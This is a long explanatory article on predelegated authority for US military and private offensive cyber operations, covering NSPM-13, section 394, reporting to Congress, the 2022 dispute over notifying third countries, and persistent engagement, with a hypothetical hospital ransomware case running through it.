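# Predelegated authority and active defense in cyber operations, and what they imply for defensive AI agents

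## What is predelegated cyber authority, and why would anyone grant it?

Predelegated cyber authority is permission, given in advance, to act against computers on someone else's network. A senior official decides which kinds of target a subordinate may act against and how much harm the subordinate may do, and the subordinate can then act within those limits without asking again. Since 2018 the United States has handled many of its military cyber operations this way, and in August 2026 it set up a program in which private companies may hack foreign criminal groups under federal direction. People who deploy defensive AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions with little or no human input at each step, now also have to decide what to authorize in advance.

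Suppose that at two in the morning ransomware, software that scrambles files so that criminals can charge for unscrambling them, is spreading through a hospital's network. The hospital's technicians can see that the infected machines take their instructions from one server, which somebody has rented from a hosting company abroad. They can cut their own network off from the server, but they cannot shut it down because it does not belong to them. Someone has to decide whether to disable it, because as long as it runs it can direct attacks on other hospitals.

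### Who could act

The military candidate is US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's command for operations in computer networks. (The Pentagon is formally the Department of Defense, but most of its current documents use Department of War, a second name it received under a September 2025 executive order.) Defense Secretary Robert Gates created the command in 2009, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). Its commander also directs the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications. *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), given to the Senate by the current holder of both posts, lists three missions for the command: defending the country against malicious foreign hackers, running and securing the military's own networks, and supporting other commanders with cyber operations.

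Cyber Command does not guard American hospitals, though they might seem to fall under the first of these. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on cyberspace operations explains that the Department of Homeland Security leads the protection of critical infrastructure, and that military cyber forces may step in after a major attack on it only when directed to. The command more often supports other agencies behind the scenes. Rudd describes it and the NSA helping the FBI and the Treasury disrupt ransomware gangs. A hospital is therefore more likely to call the FBI first, and the FBI also wants to move faster. *New FBI cyber strategy seeks faster action against hackers, larger industry role* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the bureau's new strategy aims for more frequent disruption operations and quicker warnings to victims.

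These bodies would treat the server differently depending on their purpose. A spy would enter it, copy the list of victims and leave it running, ideally without the criminals noticing. Someone defending their own network works on machines they control. An offensive cyber operation disrupts, alters or destroys data or systems on someone else's network without the owner's consent.

The Pentagon counts some operations outside its networks as defensive if they are meant to protect friendly systems, so the same action can be defensive or offensive depending on its purpose. The effect on the other party's machine is a better guide to who should approve an operation. Even this guide is limited, because spying and sabotage begin with the same break-in, and an owner who discovers an intruder cannot tell which is under way until something stops working.

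### The ladder of active defense

"Active defense" covers everything a defender does beyond passive protection such as patches and passwords, and people use the phrase for very different acts. A security vendor often means decoys on the customer's own network. The Pentagon can mean a good deal more. Its policy of "defend forward" consists of disrupting malicious activity at its source, and the Congressional Research Service notes that this may involve an aggressive active defense, with action to disrupt an adversary's network when hostile activity is merely suspected. Laid out as a ladder, with the hospital as the example, the steps look like this:

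| Step | What it would mean for the hospital | Does the machine's owner consent? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking and decoys | Cut traffic to the server; plant a fake patient database to see who opens it | Yes: the hospital owns the machines |
| Tracking beacons | Plant a file that reports its location after a thief copies and opens it | Doubtful: the file signals from a machine the hospital does not own |
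| Takedown through a provider or a court | Persuade the hosting company to suspend the account, or get a judge to order it | Yes, or a court overrides the refusal |
| Entry into the attacker's machine | Break into the server, recover the decryption keys, stop the attacking program | No |
| Destruction | Wipe the server's disks or ruin its hardware | No |

Once defenders enter the attacker's machine, they are acting without consent. In a takedown, someone with a right to the server has agreed, or a court with power over that person has decided the matter. The criminals who rented the server have not agreed, but they do not own it. The beacon is an awkward case. It does very little, so it ranks near the bottom, but it makes a stranger's computer send a signal the stranger never approved.

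A victim who breaks into the server used in the attack, or hires a company to do so, is hacking back, which US law generally forbids private parties to do. For governments, too, most of the argument is about standing permission to enter and disable other people's machines. The military already defends its own networks under standing orders, and hardly anyone objects when a technician at a base blocks a hostile address without calling the secretary of defense.

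### The parts of a delegation

The president might settle the hospital case in advance with an order like this one. The secretary of defense may authorize the commander of Cyber Command to disable servers that foreign criminal groups are using to attack American hospitals. The commander may interrupt the servers but not destroy equipment. The permission lapses after a year, and the commander must report each operation to the secretary within two days.

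That invented order has the parts any delegation needs: a person who gives the authority, a person who receives it, a class of targets, a range of permitted effects, a duration, and a duty to report. The effects ceiling is the most serious consequence the authority allows. An operation likely to exceed it, such as one that might also knock out a clinic sharing the server, must go to a higher level.

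Real authorities are usually looser. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress used the defense act for fiscal year 2019 to give the Pentagon authority to take "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks" on the government or people of the United States. The provision specifies a recipient, a place and a trigger, but whoever judges what is proportional sets the limit on effects. The reporting rules came from the previous year's act, in which Congress required notice of the use of cyber weapons and quarterly briefings for the armed services committees.

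A delegation also determines who hears objections to an operation. DefenseScoop, a defense technology outlet, quotes a 2021 paper by Gary Corn, formerly Cyber Command's top lawyer, on delegations that come with an approval process "run by the delegee, not the NSC". The NSC is the National Security Council, which settles disputes between departments for the president. Who hears the objection matters a great deal if, for example, a diplomat worries that disabling the server will offend the country where it stands. Under such a delegation, that worry would go to the department that wants to carry out the operation, not to a White House official with no stake in it.

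Standing authority also needs a way to be suspended. In March 2025 the defense secretary reportedly ordered Cyber Command to pause offensive operations against Russia for one day. The Pentagon reportedly denied it. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress might want to find out whether the order existed and how it would affect NSPM-13, the classified 2018 presidential memorandum that underlies the delegation. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether such an authority is in force on a given day.

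When operations are instead approved one at a time, a planner brings one target and one method to a senior official, who approves or rejects only that operation. This can take too long. *Internet Attacks*, a 2001 paper by Yurcik and Doss on rules of engagement for computer networks, recounts the official version of one such delay during NATO's Kosovo campaign. The Pentagon had set up a cell for offensive network attacks and had the tools ready, but by the time its lawyers cleared an attack on Serbia, the attack was no longer needed.

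Self-defense is different from predelegated authority, because a commander under attack does not need anyone to grant it. The US military's standing rules of engagement, in the 2000 version that Yurcik and Doss reproduce, treat protecting one's own unit as both a right and an obligation. That does not cover the hospital, which is not part of any commander's unit. Using force to protect American citizens and their property falls under national self-defense, which the rules say requires a competent authority to first weigh the intelligence, the state of foreign relations and the likely consequences. The rules also contain something close to predelegation, in which an authority decides about a whole class of targets before any individual engagement. Once the appropriate authority has declared a force hostile, units may engage it without waiting for it to do anything hostile.

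### Whose machine is it?

All of this assumes that the person acting has the right target. Attribution means establishing which machine, person, group or state is behind an attack, and each of these is usually harder to establish than the one before. The hospital's technicians can identify the machine by its address in their traffic logs. The hosting company may have a customer's name, which may well be false. Linking that customer to a gang, or the gang to a government, takes other evidence and usually far more time than the hospital has.

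Suppose instead that the server belongs to a dental practice in Rotterdam, and the criminals took it over months ago through a flaw the dentist never patched. The traffic reaching the hospital looks exactly the same. Disabling the server still interrupts the attack, perhaps only until the gang switches to another hijacked computer, but it also takes down the appointment book of a dentist who had no part in the attack.

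Attackers routinely work through hijacked machines. Rudd told the Senate that foreign adversaries "frequently work through (unwitting) American-owned networks and systems", so tracing an attack back from one American victim may well lead to another. This worry is as old as the idea of military hack-back. When the Pentagon announced a counter-offensive strategy in January 2000, the analyst John Pike asked whether it would start "frying the home PCs of American teen-age hackers".

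Defenders also struggle to determine intent, even with more evidence about the machine. Yurcik and Doss point out that what looks like the start of an attack may be reconnaissance, espionage or vandalism. The scrambled files make the intent clear in the hospital case, but it remains unclear when an intruder sits quietly in a power company's network.

The attribution needed depends on the step. To block an address, the hospital needs to know only that harmful traffic comes from it. Before anyone breaks into the server, someone should know what else runs there and who depends on it. Choosing the legal route can require the most difficult attribution. Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*, reports that under the August 2026 memorandum, vetted companies may act against foreign criminal groups but not against hackers directed by a state. Yet Rudd says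 that the Kremlin encourages or at least tolerates criminals who indirectly serve its purposes. If a delegation names "criminal groups" as its targets, whoever is on duty must decide whether the attackers are criminals or state-directed hackers.

### What the delegator gains and gives up

Speed is the obvious reason to delegate. Ransomware can spread through a network in less time than it takes to convene a meeting of deputies in Washington. In War on the Rocks, a national security publication, advocates of delegating authority further down the chain of command describe similar delays for marines and soldiers stationed abroad, who detect malicious activity and then have to wait for a much larger command to step in.

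Many military operations move more slowly than the hospital case and need long preparation before anything visible happens. Even then, waiting a few days for a signature can waste all that work, because operators can lose access to a foreign network when its owner replaces a router or updates some software.

Another reason to predelegate authority is that a president can't keep personally approving cyber operations once they become routine. Before 2018 the military conducted very few of them, and some of the experts who spoke to DefenseScoop attribute this mainly to a lack of clear authority. The ambition now is much larger. The Strategist's *Washington’s 2026 cyber strategy normalises offensive operations* interprets the American strategy of March 2026 as treating such operations as a routine instrument of statecraft rather than a last resort.

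Deciding in advance can also lead to better decisions. Yurcik and Doss urged the government to prepare its plans beforehand instead of making policy during an attack. An official who draws up a list of permitted targets ahead of time can consult lawyers and diplomats, but mostly can't do so during an emergency.

The delegator gives up political judgment over each act, as another example from the Kosovo campaign shows. According to a leaked part of the plan, government hackers were to get into the foreign bank accounts of Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian leader. This was attractive purely as an operation against an enemy leader, but the banks were in friendly countries. Yurcik and Doss argue that the break-in would have violated those countries' sovereignty and invited similar attacks on American banks, and that the United States stood to lose most if confidence in the banking system suffered.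 Someone at the treasury or the White House would have reason to consider that risk if the plan reached them, but a cyber commander has no particular reason to think about confidence in banks.

The hospital's server raises the same problem on a smaller scale. It is in another country, whose police may already be watching it to catch the people who use it, and the United States may soon need that country's help. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute, observes that more offensive operations will require more cooperation from allies, both to gain access and to avoid interfering with each other's work. A commander acting on standing authority can consult allies, but has to only if the delegation requires it.

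It is uncertain how much delegation speeds up operations, because approval is only one cause of delay. In 2001 Yurcik and Doss listed five obstacles to military hack-back: unforeseen technical consequences, legal limits on military action inside the United States, the need for clearance from countries whose routers lie along the route, the difficulty of identifying the attacker, and a shortage of staff. A presidential delegation can make clearance easier if it specifies when the military must ask those countries, but it does not add staff. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports that in September 2026, eight years after the military gained its wider authority, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's senior civilian for cyber policy, said of requests for cyber operations that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have". At least some of the operations that commanders want are now waiting for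 people and tools, regardless of who can approve them.

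## Who may approve a US military cyber operation, and how has that changed?

The president may approve any military cyber operation. The arguments since 2012 have been about who else may approve one and whether other departments must agree first. From 2012 to 2018, the departments needed to reach consensus. Since 2018, the president has been able to delegate approval of defined kinds of operation to the secretary of defense, who can then proceed despite objections from other departments, such as the State Department. In 2022, the Biden administration negotiated a change that would require the Pentagon to explain its decision when it proceeds over those objections. No later change to the delegation is public.

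### Approval by consensus

The first known White House policy on offensive cyber operations was Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), which President Barack Obama issued in 2012. It was secret until Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked it a year later, and it is now available online. Herb Lin's *President Biden's Policy Changes for Offensive Cyber Operations* (2022) relays a description of PPD-20 as a policy of consensus among departments, including Defense and State.

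Under a consensus rule, any of those departments can hold up an operation by not agreeing to it, and each has its own reasons to hesitate. The State Department has to deal with the country where the server is located. An intelligence agency may be reading traffic on the same server and would lose that access if Cyber Command shut it down. In CyberScoop's March 2022 article *Biden administration is studying whether to scale back Trump-era cyber authorities*, Tom Bossert, a homeland security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, said that agencies disagree about "when and why we should break things or spy on them".

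In the best-known case, Operation Glowing Symphony, Cyber Command set out in late 2016 to sabotage the accounts and servers that the Islamic State used for propaganda. The operation had a solid domestic legal basis, because successive administrations had applied Congress's authorization of military force to the group. But some of the servers were in countries outside the war zone, including allies in Europe. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that officials argued fiercely over whether to tell those countries that the operation would touch systems on their territory, a step called third-party notification. The Pentagon thought it unnecessary, while officials at the CIA, the FBI and the State Department feared that allies who found out afterwards would cooperate less. They disagreed even though the United States was already bombing the Islamic State, and the same dispute could arise over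 the next operation that runs through a third country.

People who worked under the consensus rule disagree about how much it slowed operations. John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser from 2018, wrote that the process among the departments "was frozen solid" while the administration was negotiating a replacement. He blamed the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies for wanting a stranglehold on the Pentagon, but he also blamed the Pentagon for refusing oversight from anyone. Christopher Painter, the top cyber official in Obama's State Department, admitted to CyberScoop that decisions sometimes took time, but said this was sometimes the Pentagon's own fault. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cybersecurity policy in Obama's White House, rejected the charge of excessive slowness. He said that an ally's ability to move faster did not prove that faster was right. None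 of the three is neutral, since Bolton helped replace the process and Painter and Daniel had worked in it, and none gives figures for the operations it delayed or stopped.

### Why secrecy made approval harder

The rules for covert action also created a problem for the Pentagon's lawyers. A covert action is an operation meant to have effects abroad while the government hides its role. Since 1974 Congress has required the president to approve each such program personally through a "finding", which must now be in writing and go to the House and Senate intelligence committees. In *The Domestic Legal Framework for US Military Cyber Operations* (July 2020), law professor Robert Chesney explains that the requirement is meant to prevent presidents from later claiming ignorance, which gives them a reason to reject bad ideas early. The White House therefore built a review process that includes other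 departments. Chesney accepts that this is slower and may block some good but risky ideas, but he thinks the balance is reasonable for operations that can lead to a diplomatic dispute or a war.

Congress exempted "traditional military activities" from the covert-action rules. Cyber operations have to be secret at least until they take effect, and the government often prefers not to acknowledge them even afterward. Commanders could proceed without a presidential finding only if the operation counted as a traditional military activity. Otherwise, the president had to sign a finding, and a standing executive order gave the work to the CIA unless the president chose differently.

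Lawyers read the exemption in two ways. Some focused on the word "traditional" and asked whether breaking into computers was similar enough to what armies have long done. Others relied on a compromise between Congress and the George H. W. Bush administration. Under that compromise, the exemption applied if service members commanded and carried out the whole operation, and if fighting was under way or the country's leaders had approved planning for it. Even on that reading, it was hard to tell whether the exemption covered an intrusion into the network of a country with which the United States was not at war and might never be.

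This dispute limited what the Pentagon could propose. Outside areas of active fighting, it could propose only operations that it was able to conduct openly, from computers traceable to the United States, according to a 2018 congressional report that Chesney quotes. The members of Congress who wrote the report called this "far too narrow to defend national interests" and complained that the executive branch had "squandered years" deliberating. Congress was partly responsible. It had tried to settle the matter in December 2011, but the law it passed referred only to the "legal regimes" that apply to ordinary weapons, a phrase that few people outside the dispute could have understood.

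In August 2018 Congress tried again, in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019. The resulting section of the US Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations* (2021), usually cited as 10 U.S.C. 394, classifies a clandestine military operation in cyberspace as a "traditional military activity" for the purposes of the covert-action law. "Clandestine" normally means only that an operation is meant to go unnoticed, not that the government is prepared to deny it. Section 394 defines the term to also include operations that the government does not intend to acknowledge.

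Congress attached the condition that the president or the secretary of defense must have authorized the operation. Chesney points out that this is much weaker than requiring a finding. The authorization need not be in writing, and because the secretary can give it, the White House has less reason to examine the operation or consult people outside the military. The section also lists purposes that qualify, such as defending against malicious cyber activity, but the list excludes almost nothing because it includes any operation carried out "as directed by the President or the Secretary".

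After August 2018, the secretary could approve a deniable operation abroad without a presidential finding, but might still need to ask the White House. Section 394 permits operations "when appropriately authorized" and lets the president decide what counts as appropriate.

### The four named countries

Section 1642 of the 2018 act allows "appropriate and proportional action in foreign cyberspace" against only four countries: Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. The National Command Authority (the president and the secretary of defense, or whoever is lawfully standing in for them) must first determine that one of these countries is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign of attacks", which can include attempts to influence elections. It may then authorize the secretary to respond through the head of Cyber Command to stop the attacks and deter further ones.

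The ransomware gang attacking the hospital would not meet this test, even if it hit many hospitals, unless officials concluded that one of the four governments was conducting the campaign. But an operation outside section 1642 can still be lawful. Chesney calls the section a "belt-and-suspenders" provision, which Congress passed to remove doubts about the most likely cases without conceding that the doubts were sound. Congress also specified that the section does not limit the secretary's other authority to conduct cyber operations.

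For operations outside the section, a president can usually rely on the Constitution alone. Justice Department lawyers under both parties have held that a president needs approval from Congress only for a "war", which they judge largely by whether American service members face serious danger over a long period. Administrations have similarly interpreted "hostilities" in the War Powers Resolution of 1973, which sets a sixty-day limit on fighting that Congress has not approved. Cyber operators working far from any front are in little danger, so almost no cyber operation, taken on its own, reaches either threshold. Chesney allows that cutting off a large population's electricity for a long time might. He also thinks this reasoning is becoming outdated, because the operators' safety is the wrong thing to measure if the worry is that an operation might start a wider conflict.

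American law therefore leaves the president nearly free to decide who in the executive branch approves which cyber operations. In 2018, the Pentagon had a new policy of "defend forward" and wanted to conduct operations far more often.

### What the 2018 memorandum delegates

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13) in the same month that Congress passed the defense act. The text is still classified, and outsiders know it mainly through people who have worked with it. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in a March 2020 speech that the memorandum allows the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for "time-sensitive military operations in cyberspace". According to Lin's summary of remarks by a member of the Joint Staff, which serves the country's top officers, whoever receives the authority also makes the coordination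 and approval decisions that the National Security Council would otherwise make.

The Pentagon's power to rule on other departments' objections matters more than the speed. Under PPD-20 it needed those departments' agreement, but under NSPM-13 it decides on their objections itself. According to Lin, The Washington Post reported in May 2022 that the Pentagon could override the State Department without giving a reason and without the White House knowing.

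Former officials say the memorandum is narrower than its reputation. Sean Plankey, who worked on cyber weapons at Cyber Command and then on cyber policy in Trump's White House, said in CyberScoop's 2022 article *State to gain more ability to monitor DOD cyber ops* that it contains "checks and balances" and does not let the Pentagon act unilaterally. The Joint Staff member said that "some things are always going to stay at the presidential level". These statements are compatible with the Post's account, because other departments can have a right to be heard at the outset and still have no way to stop an operation later. But almost everyone who has publicly described the limits worked for the Pentagon or for the White House that wrote them, and nobody has publicly said which things stay with the president. According to a POLITICO report that CyberScoop cites, a second classified memorandum,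 NSPM-21, amended the first, but it is not known what changed.

The clearest public outline of how the delegation works comes, oddly, from a law about paperwork. In December 2019 Congress ordered the secretary to notify it of authorities received from the president and of each "concept of operations" approved under them. The US Code lists what the second kind of notice must contain:

- the activities that the secretary has authorized;
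- their military objectives;
- the countries in which the military may carry them out;
- the relevant orders.

Approval therefore has at least two layers. The president gives the secretary an authority, and the secretary uses it to approve a plan that may cover several activities in several countries. Cyber Command then works within that plan. This arrangement looks much like the invented order for the hospital, though the required contents don't include a limit on effects or an expiry date. The classified documents may well include both.

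A decision that used to require a dispute between agencies now often falls to a single officer. When Cyber Command wants to disable a system that the NSA is secretly monitoring, someone has to weigh the operation's effect against the lost intelligence. The same person runs both organizations. In the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Lieutenant General Joshua M. Rudd, USA*, from January 2026, Rudd called this one of the most critical responsibilities of the double post. He saw an advantage in having one leader, who answers to both the secretary and the director of national intelligence, make the decision. This arrangement is faster, but the officer who judges the NSA's loss also leads the command that wants the operation. It also doesn't address the concerns of the CIA or the State Department, which have no share in the post.

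### What Congress gets to see

For more than a year, Congress could not read the policy that governed these operations. In February 2019 the Republican and Democratic leaders of the House Armed Services Committee and its subcommittee on emerging threats wrote to Trump asking for the policy, NSPM-13. After months without an answer, they put a demand for it into the next defense act. Jim Langevin, a Democrat who had signed the letter, said the administration took over 17 months to provide what Congress needed for oversight, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. After reading the memorandum, he said he was "more confident that the necessary checks are in place". His statement is probably the best evidence that the limits are real, because he belonged to the opposing party and had complained about the secrecy. He also asked for measures of success other than the number of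 operations.

Congress began adding reporting requirements in 2013 and had a fairly full set by 2020. Most notices go to the armed services committees, but covert-action findings go to the intelligence committees. The 48-hour notice of operations comes from 10 U.S.C. 395, which Congress passed in 2017 and had amended once by July 2020. The table draws on the 2021 edition of the US Code and Chesney's account of the law as of July 2020.

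| What happens | What Congress receives | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| The president delegates a cyber authority to the secretary | A written description of the authority | 15 days |
| The secretary approves a concept of operations under it | Activities, objectives, countries and orders | 15 days |
| The military conducts an operation meant to take effect abroad, outside places where US forces are in hostilities | Written notice | 48 hours |
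| The military uses a cyber capability that its lawyers have reviewed as a weapon | Written notice | 48 hours |
| Three months pass | A briefing on all offensive and significant operations | Quarterly |
| A year passes | A written report on every named operation, arranged by adversary | March 1 |

The committees must be informed, but the law does not require anyone to wait for their approval. They can object, hold hearings or cut off money, but a delegation may have been in use for two weeks before they learn that it exists.

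In its 2025 *Advance Policy Questions for Katherine Sutton*, the nominee to lead the Pentagon's cyber policy, the Senate Armed Services Committee, which receives notices of sensitive operations, complained that they "continue to be vague" and gave too little information for adequate oversight. It added that the Pentagon was often several years late with other legally required cyber reports. Sutton promised to ensure that Congress received enough information, and said the department expected to finish most of its highest-priority overdue reports by early that summer. Chesney had written in 2020 that judging whether the rules worked would take extensive interviews with the people applying them. The committee's complaint suggests that at least one of those rules, the notice requirement, was working badly in 2025.

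### The 2022 dispute over telling third countries

The Biden administration began reviewing NSPM-13 in early 2022. One person briefed on the plans told CyberScoop that officials wanted to "regularize" cyber operations, because outside combat a commander normally checks with the White House before using a weapon. Daniel said that pilots have clear rules about foreign airspace but that nothing similar exists for foreign networks, which he saw as a reason for more oversight. Painter wanted the White House in charge so it could combine cyber operations with diplomatic and economic measures, but he made an exception for an attack so urgent that the government would have to respond at once.

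Most of the dispute was about whether to notify third countries. A Russian server doing damage in the United States might be in a country that has no part in the conflict and doesn't know the server is there. The State Department wanted more say in whether and how often the government would tell such countries. Allies had been complaining. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, said that many of them resented American operations that seemed to lack structure, and feared that an operation in their networks would draw them into someone else's conflict. He put France at the top of the list. Another drawback, Daniel said, is that any country can claim the right to do whatever the United States does. There is a separate dispute in international law over whether the host country's sovereignty means its consent is required.

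The Pentagon's side worried about delay and leaks. Gary Corn, the former Cyber Command lawyer, objected to sending each case back to the National Security Council, which he said would be "basically undermining the objective of delegation", though he did not object to third-party notification as such. His description is hard to dispute. Attackers routinely rent servers in third countries, so if planners needed a separate White House decision on each of those servers, the standing authority would have little practical effect for many operations.

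Congress's leading advocates of the 2018 laws, Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican, and Senator Angus King, an independent, also opposed changing the process. They chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which had sent Congress dozens of proposals on cyber defense. In a letter to Biden, reprinted in WisPolitics' *Cyberspace solarium co-chairs urge President Biden to maintain cyberdeterrence posture* (2022), they asked him "in the strongest possible terms" to leave the process alone. They said that Congress had passed the 2018 provisions to make the country more agile, and that NSPM-13 had put this into practice. They also argued that adversaries would take any attempt to alter the memorandum as a sign that the United States lacked the will to use its cyber weapons. General Paul Nakasone, then head of Cyber Command, also warned Congress that significant changes could affect the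 command's work.

The argument about agility is the better of the two. Adversaries cannot read NSPM-13, and they judge American will mostly by what happens to their networks. It is not obvious why they would fear Cyber Command less if they learned that it now had to explain its reasons to the State Department.

By May the departments had reached an agreement. Two people familiar with the talks told CyberScoop that the State Department would be better able to monitor and weigh in on third-party notifications, and that both departments felt they had won important points. According to the Washington Post, as relayed by Lin, the Pentagon would now have to keep both the White House and the State Department informed of Cyber Command's reasons for going ahead.

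By that account, the State Department gained the right to an explanation, but the Pentagon could still proceed over its objection. The White House would hear about the objection and could step in. The change is modest on paper but may matter more in practice, because an official who must justify in writing why an ally's concerns should be set aside will sometimes decide to respect them. Biden had not yet signed the agreement when these reports appeared. If he signed it later, the text has stayed secret, like the original.

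Mark Montgomery, who helped draft the 2018 laws as a Senate staff member, thought the change would make things harder for Cyber Command, and said that nobody would know it was an overcorrection until an operation failed. Outsiders have also had little evidence for the opposite view, because an ally offended by the Pentagon working unannounced in its networks will probably complain in private.

### Lin's proposal for a public list

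Lin, who studies cyber policy at Stanford, thought the government should specify the few offensive operations that need the president's approval and let the secretary of defense approve the rest. He considered the dispute poorly framed as a choice between the White House approving every operation and the Pentagon approving them all.

Lin's argument starts with nuclear weapons, whose use only the president may order. For some years, however, the commander of North American air defense had advance authority to use them against attacking Soviet bombers. Lin says that people now generally regard such delegation as a bad idea. A nuclear strike involves trade-offs between conflicting national aims and a risk that the war will spread, and he thinks such choices belong to the country's highest elected officials. In most cyber operations, by contrast, the attacker can largely control the effects,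 which may be so slight that the target barely notices. Lin therefore says that requiring the president's approval for all of them "makes little sense indeed", but he thinks the nuclear reasoning still applies to the few that could have strategic effects.

Lin's main example is any operation that could reasonably be expected to affect an adversary's nuclear command and control, the systems its leaders use to direct their nuclear forces. He would require explicit presidential authority for such operations. Operations against satellites would not need it unless they also affected nuclear command and control. He accepts that others could reasonably draw the line elsewhere. He mainly wanted the Biden administration to publish more about where the line falls, with examples, because it is "not particularly reassuring" to hear only that some decisions stay with the president and others do not. Jacquelyn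 Schneider, a colleague at the Hoover Institution, worries less than Lin does about cyber operations escalating, but she also wanted clarity about what the Pentagon can do on its own.

Such a list would be useful even to people who trust the Pentagon. If operators know that any operation affecting nuclear command systems needs the president's approval, they do not have to judge whether a particular system is important enough to require it. Someone would still have to decide what an operation can "reasonably be expected" to affect, and a satellite that carries nuclear orders may also carry ordinary military traffic. Publishing the list would also show adversaries where an American response is likely to be slowest. That seems a minor drawback for nuclear command systems, since the United States presumably wants adversaries to believe that nobody will interfere with such systems casually.

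Daniel suggested to CyberScoop that the review should be broader and more senior when an operation carries more diplomatic risk, causes more disruption or is more likely to set a precedent. This more flexible approach would catch cases that a list of targets misses, such as a minor operation in the network of an easily offended ally. But somebody has to estimate those risks each time, which brings back much of the case-by-case work that delegation was supposed to avoid. Lin's approach puts more of the judgment into the rule itself, which makes it easier to apply quickly and easier for outsiders to check.

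### Since 2025

Soon after Trump returned to office in January 2025, his officials suggested they might loosen the rules further. At her confirmation hearing that May, Sutton said the Pentagon needed to reevaluate its policies and authorities, including NSPM-13 (Defense One, 2025). The Record's *DOD cyber policy nominee vows to ‘revaluate’ offensive cyber guardrails* reports that she also named the legislation that made cyber operations a traditional military activity. She was more cautious in her written answers to the committee, where she promised to review the department's authorities and ask for more if she found gaps.

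No results of that review are public. In his January 2026 answers, Rudd said in general terms that the Pentagon may conduct operations in foreign cyberspace to disrupt malicious activity against the United States. He listed having the necessary authorities among the next commander's challenges but did not say that any were missing. He also said that Cyber Command's national mission force would respond to a destructive attack on the country by imposing costs on the attacker "when directed by the President". That phrase may be a hint about which decisions the president has kept, though nominees choose such wording for safety as much as for precision.

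The August 2026 memorandum on foreign criminal groups created a separate chain of approval. The program has one executive director from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security, according to the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026). *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*, a law firm's guide, says the program's review and approval process resembles NSPM-13's in many respects. Neither the fact sheet nor the guide announces a change to the military's own delegation.

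The public record therefore does not show whether the secretary's authority changed in 2025 or 2026. Because the memorandum is classified, the lack of a public record is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Trump could have widened the authority without announcing it publicly, although the armed services committees should have received notice within 15 days. If he narrowed it, even the committees might not have been told, because the notice requirement that Congress created in 2019 covers authorities the president delegates and does not mention those he takes back.

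## What has Cyber Command done with this freedom, and has it worked?

Since 2018 Cyber Command has interrupted the work of foreign propagandists, criminal gangs and military units, usually for a few days and occasionally for longer. Some of these interruptions were useful because they came when even a short delay helped. There is much less evidence that constant operations wear adversaries down or teach them restraint, and China's record suggests that they do not. Most operations remain secret, so outsiders must judge the command by the few cases that officials chose to describe or leak.

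### The argument against waiting

Cyber Command's doctrine, persistent engagement, is to contest adversaries continuously instead of waiting to respond to major attacks. Much of the reasoning comes from Michael Fischerkeller of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Pentagon, and Richard Harknett of the University of Cincinnati, who spent 2016 as a scholar in residence at the command. They made their case in *Deterrence Is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017).

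A government deters an attack by threatening a punishment that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit them. This can work with nuclear weapons, because one attack would be a catastrophe and the victim would have strong reason to carry out the threat. Fischerkeller and Harknett argue that computer networks are different because they are all connected, so rivals are in constant contact and somebody is always trying to get in. Most intrusions are too small to justify a serious punishment, and attackers know this. But many small thefts can add up to a large loss while a government waits for an attack big enough to punish.

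They concluded that the United States should take the initiative, with its operators finding the servers and tools that adversaries are preparing to use and interfering with them early, so that adversaries have to spend time on repairs. They still favored deterrence against cyberattacks destructive enough to count as acts of war. They think deterrence works against these attacks, since states have hardly ever launched one.

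The theory's more ambitious claim is that rivals will develop tacit limits on cyber operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett adapted an idea from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote that enemies can fight an "agreed battle" within bounds that neither has put in writing. States already keep nearly all their cyber operations below the level of armed conflict, because they can gain a lot there without risking a war. The two scholars expect each side to learn through repeated contact which actions the other tolerates and which it will resist. Other scholars fear that the same contact will provoke retaliation.

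Limits can form this way only if the other side understands what an operation is meant to communicate. When a server stops working, its owner may blame Cyber Command, a rival gang or a bad software update. Even an owner who guesses correctly may not know which activities the Americans object to. Cyber Command seems to have recognized this problem. In October 2018, according to The New York Times, it messaged Russian operatives directly to say that the Americans had identified them and were tracking their work. But a government that wants to be able to deny its operations can't explain many of them this way.

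### Defending forward and hunting forward

In its 2015 cyber strategy, the Pentagon promised to defend the country against cyberattacks "of significant consequence". In 2018 it set a much lower threshold, promising to "defend forward to disrupt or halt malicious cyber activity at its source", including activity below the level of armed conflict. This made Fischerkeller and Harknett's reasoning official policy, and it depended on the delegation that President Trump had signed a month earlier. Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (2026) notes that the Biden-era Pentagon also embraced defend forward in its 2023 strategy.

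The policy covers both "hunt forward" missions and operations on adversaries' networks, which raise very different questions of authority because only the first have the network owner's consent. In a hunt forward mission, a partner government asks a Cyber Command team to help search the government's own networks for intruders. The team works beside local staff, collects samples of any malicious software and helps remove it. Because all of this happens on machines whose owner has agreed, these missions belong near the bottom of the ladder of active defense, even though the team may be thousands of miles from home.

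The command is much more open about the invited missions. Rudd told the Senate that its teams have deployed more than a hundred times in recent years, to over 30 countries, and completed more than two dozen hunt forward missions in 2025. The teams often publish the malicious software they find. An attacker can then no longer use that software against anyone who has updated their defenses, which probably sets the attacker back for longer than losing a server for a day.

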